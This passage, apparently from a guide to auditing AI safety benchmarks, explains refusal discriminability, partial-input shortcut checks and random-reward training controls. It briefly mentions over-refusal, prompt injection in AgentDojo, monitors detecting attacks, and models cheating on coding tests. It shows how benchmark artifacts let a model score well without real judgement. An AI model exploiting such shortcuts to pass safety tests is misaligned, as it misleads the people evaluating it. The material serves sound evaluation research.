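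Agent evaluations have begun to make the same distinction. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports refusal rates for both harmful and harmless tasks, along with the harm done when the agent does not refuse. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) uses a judge to separate justified refusals from unnecessary ones when fixed rules are not enough.

### Readiness to refuse and ability to discriminate

Paired requests show whether a model refuses too much, but two pairs of refusal rates can be hard to compare. If training raises both rates, the model may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, more willing to refuse anything, or both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made under uncertainty, measures these changes separately.

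The theory treats each request as producing some amount of evidence that it is harmful. Unsafe requests produce more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower c means that the model refuses more readily. Both can be calculated from H, the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F, the share of safe requests that it refuses:

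d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume the evidence follows bell curves of equal width in both groups. In this invented example, a developer compares a starting model with two trained copies.

| Model | Refuses unsafe requests | Refuses safe requests | d′ | c |
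|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Copy A | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| Copy B | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.00 |

Both copies would gain 15 points on a benchmark containing only harmful requests, but only Copy B has become better than the starting model at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Copy A has just lowered its threshold.

The same calculation helps interpret the GPT-2 copies that Chehbouni and colleagues trained. The copy trained only on helpful data refused almost nothing, with a d′ near 0 and a c of about 3.1. The copy trained on the full dataset had a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about 0.07. The safety data was therefore associated with somewhat better discrimination and a much greater readiness to refuse. Both estimates are rough, because the first copy refused so rarely and the keyword search may have counted some of the second copy's confused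 apologies as refusals.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used this method in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* to study system prompts, the instructions that developers place before a user's request. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, such as instructions to answer directly, refuse unsafe requests or ask for clarification. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a rule for uncertain cases.

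The prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused. Average c was 0.553 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusing, and all 13 models moved in this direction. d′ also differed between kinds of prompt, but the differences were smaller and varied between models. Clearer instructions lowered c from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for explicit prompts with a rule for uncertain cases. d′ was 2.36 for the vague prompts and 2.41 for the explicit ones, and the researchers found no significant effect of clarity on discrimination.

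For a model with exactly these average values, the clearer prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 75% to 80% and refusals of safe ones from about 4.6% to 5.8%. A benchmark with only unsafe requests would show a gain of 5 points, even though nobody had trained the model and its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones had hardly changed. An audit should therefore use the same system prompt before and after training.

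The study has several limits. Ten of the models received 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest, but the three most advanced received only 28 to 30. A language model judged the responses, and its final labels matched those of one human rater on 68.6% of 105 sampled responses. The analysis counted safe alternatives and requests for clarification as non-refusals, so a model that answered a harmful request with safe advice appeared to have missed the danger. The main result still held when the researchers compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests.

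Training can change discrimination too. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) studied when models decide to act, using a scale of evidence that a program calculated by rule. Steering moved the models' criterion, while training them on labels calculated from the same scale improved their discrimination.

Auditors should also calculate d′ for constant policies. A refusal rate of 100% would make z infinite, so Gupta and Tanwisuth added a small correction to the counts. With 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests, that correction gives an always-refuse policy a d′ of about 0.27, although such a policy cannot tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The error is small compared with the models' average d′, which ranged from 0.98 to 4.08, but it could matter when an auditor compares two similar models.

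### Policies that pass without judging harm

A benchmark passes this check when every policy that ignores the items scores poorly, but it can still reward the wrong kind of judgement. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that classifying an agent's response as refusal or compliance leaves out the scope of the action. An agent asked to delete one old file might delete the whole folder. A scorer that looked only for refusal would mark this as a correct response to a harmless request.

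A policy could also respond to the items without judging harm, for example by refusing every request that contains the word "bomb". This policy could beat all the constant policies on a benchmark whose harmful requests often use that word. XSTest's safe prompts would expose some rules of this kind because they contain alarming words too, but they would not expose a rule based on a clue that the benchmark's writers left in by accident, such as the length of the request or how it begins.

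## Hiding part of each test item to find shortcuts

A partial-input baseline is a predictor that is given everything in a test item except the part that should determine the answer. It is a harder test for a benchmark than a constant policy, which ignores the whole item. If a photograph determines whether a request is dangerous, a predictor without access to the photograph should do no better than chance. If it does better, the rest of the item contains a shortcut, and a model could raise its safety score by learning it.

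### How shortcuts enter a benchmark

Shortcuts usually appear because benchmark builders produce safe and unsafe items, or true and false answers, in different ways, such as in different writing styles. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so its true answers often deny something. About 25% of them start with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false answers.

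Language models introduce their own patterns when they write test items. HaluEval QA pairs correct answers with false ones written by a language model. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. For MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo was used to expand an older test from four options per question to ten. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to pick the right option without seeing the question. The model scored 39% on the older test, where guessing earns 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing earns 10%.

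Builders may also collect the two classes from different places. AgentHarm-Traj contains 731 steps from the records of AI agents, each labeled safe or unsafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, found that every step's label is determined by which of two source subsets it came from. A model judging the steps might never see the source subset, but items from different sources often differ in ways it does see, such as length, formatting or image size.

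Attack templates can also create shortcuts. AgentDojo tests agents by placing malicious instructions in the text that their tools return, and its attack templates always wrap this text in the same pair of tags. In a set of 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, all 352 unsafe steps contain the tags, as do 321 of the 868 safe ones. The tags also mark the text as coming from an untrusted source, so a model that uses them is not necessarily relying on a shortcut.

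### Running the check

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes four steps. The auditor chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a model from scratch on the reduced training examples, and scores it on the reduced test examples. Which part to hide depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

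| Test item | Hide | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | The question | The answer options |
| Request with a photograph | The photograph | The request, or the size and format of the image file |
| Request with a photograph | The request | The photograph |
| Record of an agent's actions | The request and the details of each action | Tool names, lengths and tags |
| Answer based on a document | The document | The answer |

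Many safety benchmarks have no training examples, so the auditor has to divide the test items. In five-fold cross-validation, the predictor learns from four fifths of the items and predicts the remaining fifth, and the auditor repeats this until every item has been predicted. Related items must stay on the same side of each split. The benchmark MSSBench pairs each photograph with several requests. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) divided it by request in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, and 58.5% of the records shared a photograph with a record on the other side of the split. A table of file lengths could then recover the held-out labels perfectly, because the lengths identified photographs already used in training.

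Holding out a larger group of items tests whether a shortcut works beyond the items that revealed it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recorded the usual label for each tool name in the AgentDojo steps and used it to label new steps. This lookup had an F1 of 0.901 on held-out steps from the same domains, such as banking or travel, and 0.495 on steps from a domain not used to build it. Few tools appear in more than one domain, so the lookup mostly captured this benchmark's vocabulary.

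If the predictor is simple, such as a weighted sum of word counts, the auditor can see what the clue is. A language model can find subtler clues, but it is harder to tell what they are. The model that Chandak and colleagues used scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone without any training on the task, and 41% after training. An auditor who removes the question and prompts a model without training it may therefore miss much of the leak.

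A policy that always gives the same answer can have high accuracy when one label is common, so many audits report the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The proportion of unsafe items does not affect it.

Comparing a predictor that sees part of each item with one that sees the full item shows how much the hidden part adds. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* studies detectors that use a model's internal activity to find answers that a document doesn't support. On long financial documents, a detector given the question, document and answer scored 0.97 out of 1. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above the baseline, so the document contributed some signal, but much less than a reader would assume from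 the 0.97 score.

### Sentence pairs and chest X-rays

The method became well known through natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or does neither. For a dataset called SNLI, paid workers read picture captions and wrote a sentence of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It labelled 67.0% correctly, about twice the score from always choosing the most common label. Negation was one clue that a sentence was false. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, one worker wrote that she was not taking money for them.

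Poliak and colleagues found similar leaks in other datasets the same year. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) summarises their results as showing that the problem was worst where people had been asked to write sentences for the dataset. Using a language model instead of paid workers does not solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two classifiers trained on the workers' sentences scored 64% and 72% on SNLI, but 82% and 88% on sentences from GPT-4.

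Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In most of these studies, all the COVID-19 images came from one dataset and the others from elsewhere. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020) reports that a network could still identify which dataset an image came from after the researchers blacked out the centre of the image, which removed most of the lungs.

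DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as the earlier studies. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Swapping the small markers that label the patient's left and right sides changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at new hospitals can miss a shortcut that both sets of images share, such as the patient's position. Similarly, a second safety benchmark built in the same way as the first offers equally weak reassurance.

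### Multiple-choice tests without the question

TruthfulQA's 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and superstition. In the original multiple-choice version, each question has one correct answer and several wrong ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), written by the researcher Alex Turner under a pen name, showed that two rules could find many of the correct answers without using the question.

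The first rule eliminates any answer that would make another answer true, because only one can be correct. If "Jesus turned water into wine" were correct, "water can be turned into wine" would be correct too, so the first cannot be the answer. The second rule picks the answer least like the others, because several wrong answers are often paraphrases of each other. Turner checked 256 questions by hand and calculated that a decision tree combining the rules could reach 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. Another researcher, Alex Cloud, pointed out a logical flaw in the first rule, so the true figure may be slightly lower. A working version that used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the rules scored 66.6%. GPT-4 had scored 60% with the questions visible when OpenAI released it.

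The TruthfulQA team responded with a new version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer, matched in length and format where possible. They tested various models on both versions, found very similar performance, and concluded that past results were probably sound. They also argued that the extra options in the old version did not seem to give the answer away, because nearly all the models did better with two options. This argument is weak because guessing earns 50% on the new version and only about 22% on the old one, so a model could benefit from the extra options and still score higher without them.

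The similarity in performance is better evidence, although it would also appear if the strongest models were both the most truthful and the best at spotting paraphrases. The original scoring method calculated the probability the model gave each answer separately, so the model could not compare them. The shortcut became a practical concern as evaluators began to show models all the options at once. The authors still recommended the new version, in case future models exploited the old one.

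The new version can also often be answered without the questions. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer pairs alone, and it chose correctly in 83% of pairs it had not seen in training. Some of this accuracy may come from real knowledge, since a model that knows you cannot drown by looking at your reflection can reject an answer that says you can. The result therefore does not establish that the model relied on writing style.

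Namjoo and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using a predictor with no knowledge of the world, a logistic regression that combined six features of each answer into a probability. The features were whether the answer opened with a negation, how many negations it contained, how much it hedged, its length in words, the average length of its words and how varied they were. The regression labelled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. Accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations, the largest drop for any single feature.

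The same six features were also applied to 13 other benchmarks. The AUC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA and 0.821 on MedHallu, a test of medical hallucinations, but only 0.509 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Leaks also spread when benchmarks reuse items. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the AUC on those examples was 0.971.

A shortcut can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. WMDP-Bio uses multiple-choice questions to test for biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm, so developers who try to remove this knowledge want a low score. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the questions. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), three models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer options alone. If they had been guessing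 independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. A model could lose the dangerous knowledge and still get many of these 405 right, which would hide part of the developers' success. The researchers therefore also report scores on the other 868 questions.

### Photographs and their file sizes

MSSBench's chat part tests whether a model notices when the situation in a photograph makes an ordinary request dangerous. A user might ask for camera settings to photograph moving trains, once from above a rail yard and once while standing on the track. The request is the same in both cases, so the correct label depends on the photograph.

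Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found that image size alone is often enough to predict the safety label. The rule "unsafe if the longest side exceeds 640 pixels" labels 82.3% of the 1,200 cases correctly. When they chose the best cutoff on one half of the benchmark and tested it on the other, they got 640 pixels in 197 of 200 random splits and the same accuracy, so the result does not depend on tuning the rule to the test. The benchmark's builders had taken the safe photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, and the unsafe ones from the web, where images tend to be larger.

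Barrios and Barrios also made a corrected set of 88 pairs whose photographs match in size. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model or rule | All 1,200 cases | Corrected set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Image-size rule | 82.3 | 50.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3 | 84.1 |
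| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2 | 71.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8 | 66.5 |

On the full benchmark, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beats a rule based on image size alone. But on the corrected set, the rule falls to chance while the models' scores stay about the same or rise, so the models were probably not relying on image size. The corrected set is too small to distinguish models whose scores differ by 4.5 points or less. It may also still leak slightly, since a classifier trained on other file details within the set reached an AUC of 0.597.

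To make such leaks visible, Barrios and Barrios propose that builders publish a Benchmark Card with seven measured fields. Two record how well the image file alone and the request alone predict the label. A third identifies any property of the files that determines the label, and a fourth measures how much a model's scores depend on the situation instead of on whether that situation is safe. The other three report how often models rate the unsafe scene as riskier but still label it wrongly, how well a threshold set without labels works when unsafe scenes are rare, and whether a corrected set exists.

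Risk ratings separate a model's ability to tell safe scenes from unsafe ones and its readiness to say "unsafe", much as d′ and c do. On MSSBench chat, the small model Qwen3.5-2B rated the unsafe scene as riskier in 88.0% of pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in 40.0%.

The researchers completed cards for six benchmarks and found a leak through image files only in MSSBench chat. Other labels followed from the benchmark's design. HoliSafe pairs a safe and an unsafe request with the same photograph, and the best of 14 open models reached an AUC of 0.914 when given only the request. Seven of the 14 did better without the photograph. Wording that reveals danger is a legitimate part of such a task, but a high score on HoliSafe is weak evidence that a model understands what it sees.

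### When one half of the item is enough

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported an audit of five benchmarks of requests with photographs. The labels in all five could be predicted from the images alone. In three of them, a linear classifier predicted the labels from just a coarse grid of colours, with an AUC of 0.895 on part of MOSSBench, 0.989 on VLGuard and 1.000 on MMSafeAware.

On MSSBench and VSCBench, the colour grid scored close to chance. The researchers then used probes, simple classifiers that read the internal activity of a vision-language model. The probes read only the activity from the model's processing of the photograph, before it reached the request, but they scored between 0.876 and 0.899 on photographs they had not seen in training.

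Barrios and Barrios found no file leak in VSCBench, but the two results are compatible. A photograph of someone standing on a railway track looks dangerous whatever the person asks. A probe that detects this uses real evidence about the scene, which counts as success if the benchmark is meant to test hazard recognition. It is a shortcut only if the benchmark is meant to test whether models combine the scene with the user's intent. Perfect separation of the classes by a colour grid is harder to justify for either purpose.

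Pairing the same photograph with a harmless and a harmful request removes the image shortcut but can create one in the text. Zhang and colleagues built 198 such pairs from MOSSBench. A probe given the request with a blank grey image reached an AUC of 0.9645, slightly above the 0.9390 for a probe given the request with the photograph. Removing every pair that contained a word from a list of 80 hazard terms made little difference, because the harmful and harmless requests also differed in phrasing.

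The researchers therefore crossed two kinds of scene with two kinds of request.

| | Request to describe the scene | Request for help with an action |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe scene** | Safe | Safe |
| **Hazardous scene** | Safe | Unsafe |

A rule that uses only the photograph must give both hazardous-scene cases the same score, so it can rank the unsafe case first at most half the time. A rule that uses only the request has the same limit on the two action cases. Probes that used both ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups for the model Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2-2.2B.

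These results show that the models' internal activity contains the necessary information about the scene and the request, but not that the models combine it. Probes that received separately processed photographs and requests, side by side, scored 93.0% and 85.9%, most of the way to the full result. The researchers also did not test whether the models' own answers were safe. All the requests to describe a scene came from eight templates, so the repaired test has a repeated pattern of its own.

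### Whether models use the shortcut

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a model could score well by using a clue, but not that it does, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models relied on such clues in sentence pairs. They chose examples that a partial-input baseline had labelled correctly and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed, leaving the sentence with the clue untouched. A model that relied on the clue would keep giving the old answer.

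Their RoBERTa model usually changed its answer on the edited SNLI examples. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when an edit changed the correct label from neutral to entailment, so the title slightly overstates the result. A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on clues in part of the input, depending on the task and data.

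Demirkiran and Ernstberger organise the evidence into three levels:

- A simple rule that sees only the clue can predict the labels.
- The model's decisions tend to follow the clue.
- The model's decisions change when an auditor edits the clue and leaves everything relevant to safety alone.

The second level can mislead because a good model's decisions will correlate with any clue that tracks the correct labels. In LinuxArena, a test of agents working on live software, attacks tend to use shorter commands, and average command length alone reaches an AUC of 0.910. But among records with commands of similar length, an AI monitor still separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.896, compared with 0.607 for length, so it was not simply measuring command length. The third level gives the strongest evidence, and its results can differ between models. Editing tags and tool names in AgentDojo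 records noticeably shifted one model's decisions and hardly changed another's.

Barrios and Barrios padded every MSSBench photograph to the same square size and retested four open models. The AUCs of the two best fell by only 0.013 and 0.006, so neither had been relying on size. The researchers also looked at the 212 cases that the size rule gets wrong, where a model that followed the rule would do badly. None of the commercial models showed a clear drop in accuracy on these cases.

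An auditor can use the same division to interpret a gain from training. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on 800 of a benchmark's 1,000 items and the wrong answer on the other 200. Training raises a model's overall score from 70% to 80%, which could happen in at least two ways.

| Items | Before training | After learning the intended ability | After learning the shortcut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
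| Shortcut gives the right answer (800) | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Shortcut gives the wrong answer (200) | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| All (1,000) | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The overall score cannot show whether a model learned the intended skill or a shortcut. Comparing it with a random-reward run might not show this either, because an intended reward based on labels with the same shortcut can teach the shortcut where a random reward would not. Developers should therefore report scores before and after training separately for items that can be answered with part hidden and items that cannot. A shortcut that today's models ignore can still matter, because training on similar data rewards them for finding it.

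### Why a failed baseline does not clear a benchmark

Some shortcuts appear only when a predictor is given two parts of an item together. Suppose the unsafe items in a benchmark combine large photographs with questions or small photographs with commands, while the safe items combine large photographs with commands or small photographs with questions. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the photograph's size nor the form of the request predicts the label on its own, but the two together always do. Feng and colleagues built a dataset like this by adding one code word to each sentence of a pair, so that only the combination revealed the label.

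They also found a milder case in real data. A classifier that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so one apparently useless word let the classifier solve 15% of the examples it had failed. For instance, the word "camera" helped it decide that a sentence about a crying boy was false, probably because people facing a camera in photographs are usually smiling.

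A stronger predictor may also find shortcuts that a weaker one missed. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and its builders selected items partly to reduce the number that models could answer without the context. Models that were given only the options, with no training on them, did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, as intended. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. An audit report should therefore name the predictor, the features it was given and the data it was trained on, instead of stating that a benchmark has no shortcuts.

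### Repairs and what they cost

Builders can rewrite items so that the clue no longer predicts the answer, for example by adding negations to false answers. This keeps the benchmark at full size, but someone has to check that every new answer still matches its true or false label. Rewriting may also remove only the clues that the builders had in mind. TruthfulQA's new version matches answers for length and format where possible, but they still contain plenty of clues that the six-feature classifier can use.

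Pruning removes the worst items and leaves the rest unchanged, so their labels need no new checks. Namjoo and colleagues' method, Audit-Prune, gives each pair of answers a score, b, for how strongly it reinforces the leak:

b = sum of |β| × |Δz|

Here Δz is the difference between the true and false answers on one feature, in standard deviations, and β is the feature's weight in the classifier. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. The program removes the pair with the highest b, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC falls to a chosen limit. It then restores any removed pair that can be added back without pushing the AUC over the limit.

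With a limit of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%. At the same size, the AUC was 0.528 with Audit-Prune and 0.603 with AFLite, an older filtering method. The ranking of 14 open models stayed similar after pruning (correlation 0.915), but random subsets of the same size preserved it better, averaging 0.961. Pruning may also remove good items. Many questions are about myths, so "No" is often the right way to begin an answer, and a set with fewer such answers is a slightly different test of truthfulness.

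The researchers also checked whether pruning affects what models learn from the data. They had a language model write 131 new "reversed" pairs, in which the false answers had the style of TruthfulQA's true ones, then checked the pairs against written sources. A classifier built on the language model Llama-3.2-3B chose correctly in 26.7% of the reversed pairs after training on the full TruthfulQA and in 45.0% after training on the pruned set. The second score is still below chance, so the misleading style was still causing errors. On 131 pairs with natural wording, the scores were 63.4% and 61.1%, with no clear difference between them. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on the reversed pairs.

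Matched pairs control a clue by design, but matching can leave far fewer items. MSSBench chat shrank from 600 pairs to 88. For a model that scores 80%, the 95% margin of error would grow from about 2.3 points to 5.9 if the cases were independent, enough to hide many real improvements. Matching one part of the items can also expose a clue in another part, as happened with the shared photographs. Crossing scenes with requests solves that problem, but builders need requests that make sense with both scenes and must check the label of every combination.

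Builders of multiple-choice tests can remove the options altogether and use answer matching, in which the model writes its own answer and a second model checks it against a reference. Chandak and colleagues measured how well answer matching and multiple choice agreed with exact grading on a set of mathematics problems. Answer matching scored 0.97 and multiple choice 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also found that answer matching cost no more to run. However, it works only when a question is specific enough to have one recognisable answer, and the score depends on the second model's judgement. It therefore suits a factual benchmark such as WMDP-Bio better than one in which a model can respond safely in many ways.

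## Training with a random reward

The checks so far need only the benchmark and some trained models or simple predictors. A benchmark can pass all of them while its users still credit a higher score to the wrong cause. Measuring how much of a gain depends on the reward requires training the model again with a random reward. The comparison is only as reliable as the match between the two runs, so most of the work is keeping everything except the reward the same.

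### Setting up the control run

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model with the intended reward. Record the prompts, the settings and every reward.
2. Go back to the same starting model and repeat the training, but replace each reward with one drawn by chance, whatever the model wrote.
3. Choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from each run by the same rule, and score both on the benchmark.
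4. Repeat both runs with several random seeds, which determine chance events such as the responses the model samples, and with a model from at least one other family.

Each mismatch between the runs offers another explanation for a difference in their scores.

| What must match | What a mismatch could do |
|---|---|
| Training prompts | A set with more harmful requests could change how often the model refuses under any reward |
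| Number of steps and responses per prompt | The longer run has more time to change, for better or worse |
| Optimizer and learning rate | Larger updates move one model further from its starting point |
| Penalties | A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model holds one score closer to its original value |
| Choice of checkpoint | Picking the best of many checkpoints for one run and the last for the other favours the first |
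| Rate and spread of the rewards | One run may learn from more of its prompts, or receive stronger pushes |
| Test prompt and scorer | The scores may differ even if the models behave alike |

The rate is easy to get wrong, because a fair coin seems like the natural choice. Suppose that a share p of the responses to a prompt earn 1 and the rest earn 0. After GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, the two kinds of response receive these values:

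rewarded response: +√((1 − p) / p)

unrewarded response: −√(p / (1 − p))

With a fair coin as the reward, the normalized advantages are +1 and −1. If a safety judge approves 90% of responses, they are +0.33 and −3, so the intended reward strongly penalizes a few failures, while the coin rewards and penalizes responses equally. The coin also produces more groups with mixed rewards, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every response receives the same reward. With four responses per prompt and independent draws, all four rewards would match in 66% of groups at the judge's 90% approval rate, compared with 12.5% for the coin.

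The random reward should give 1s at the rate recorded in the main run, including any rise during training. For a closer match, each group can receive as many 1s as the same prompt's group did in the main run, assigned to responses at random. If the intended reward is a graded score, the random one should be graded too, because a coin toss would change the reward's form as well as remove its information. When *Jev-as-a-Reward* replaced its judge's probabilities with yes-or-no verdicts, attack success fell by less than it had with the probabilities.

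Matching the amount of training does not isolate the effect of the reward. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. The model beat a baseline trained with the same amount of computing on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations, and its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 points. Extra computing cannot explain this gain, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the new rewards from that of the new conversations. A random-reward run would keep the conversations and randomize only the rewards.

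Repeating the runs costs money. One run in *Spurious Rewards* took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, so training two models of that size with two rewards and three seeds per reward would occupy the same machine for 12 days. The random-reward runs don't need a judge, however, which removes one expense. Several seeds are worth the cost because training runs vary. For that reason, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models that learn to cheat on coding tests, reports four or five runs per condition.

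### Random rewards on mathematics problems

The best-known use of this control is in mathematics, and its results are not evidence that random rewards raise safety scores. Shao and colleagues released *Spurious Rewards* in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each problem, with no penalty for departing from the starting model. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which the starting model scored 49.4%. The table shows the gains after 300 training steps.

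| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---:|
| Correct answers | Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Its answer is the starting model's most common one in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | Its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A draw with a 50% chance succeeds | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts an answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

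The reward-specific gain is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points, about 26% of the total gain. The other 74% also appeared with a random reward, which had no connection with what the model wrote.

These shares depend on when training stops. After 150 steps, the model scored 78.2% with correct answers and 65.0% with random rewards, so the reward-specific gain was 13.2 points, or 46% of the total. Scores rose more slowly with the random reward and were still catching up. With the format reward, the score fell from 71.4% at 150 steps to about 63% at 300. A developer who chose the stopping point after seeing these curves could make the intended reward look much more or much less important, so the checkpoint rule has to be set beforehand. Reporting scores throughout training would also show whether the gap was closing.

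The researchers also varied the probability of a random reward. Probabilities of 0.001, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 all led to gains of 15 to 20 points in this experiment, but at different speeds, so a comparison at a fixed training step would depend on the probability. A probability of 0 changed nothing, because every response then earned the same reward.

The starting score was also sensitive to the prompt. When the researchers put meaningless Latin filler text before the problems, the untrained model scored 68.8%, 19.4 points higher than with its default prompt. Changing the prompt could therefore produce much of the apparent gain from training. This matters more for the total gain than for the reward-specific gain, which compares two trained models and does not use the starting score.

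Of the four alternative rewards, only the random reward is a proper negative control. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by one of the co-authors, notes that only this reward is independent of what the model generates. The format reward trains the model to follow an instruction, and the majority answer is often correct.

A further problem is that the incorrect-label run changed the training problems as well as the reward. The researchers trained only on problems where the starting model's majority answer was wrong, and these were presumably harder. Subtracting the run's 24.1-point gain from the 29.1-point gain with correct labels would therefore not isolate the effect of correct labels. A matched comparison would train a second model on the same selected problems with correct labels.

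### Other models and newer problems

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo families. Random, incorrect-label and format rewards nearly always failed to improve the Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. The OLMo models improved significantly only when the reward tracked correct answers. A team would have concluded that random rewards do nothing if it had tested only OLMo, or that the reward hardly matters if it had tested only Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Shao and colleagues recommend using such rewards as diagnostic controls and testing training methods on diverse model families.

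Model size also mattered. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to benefit from random rewards only after 100 steps, and gained 4.9 points on AMC, a set of competition problems. Some models that had already been through reinforcement learning barely improved with any reward, even one for correct answers. A random-reward run is not very informative for these models, because there is little gain to explain.

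The benefit also shrank on new problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with correct answers and 10.2 with either random rewards or incorrect labels. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the model's training data had been collected, correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, so the researchers warn against interpreting differences below about 2 points. Even so, the difference between the two editions is a good reason to repeat the subtraction on new items. A model may improve greatly under any reward on a safety benchmark that has been public for years, but not on requests written last month.

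### When random rewards help

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, proposed a rule for predicting which models benefit. They argue that a model tolerates noisy rewards on tasks it can already do, and measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives c correct answers in n attempts at a problem, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

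Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model that is right in 5 of 16 attempts has a pass@4 of 1 − 330/1,820 = 0.82. It usually fails on a single try, but four tries usually include a correct answer.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on mathematics or logic problems, using DAPO, an algorithm closely related to GRPO. The table shows some of the models' scores, in percent. Operation is part of the reasoning test KOR-Bench, SynLogic consists of synthetic puzzles, and BBH contains multi-step reasoning tasks.

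| Model and test | Start | Correct reward | Random reward | Reward-specific gain |
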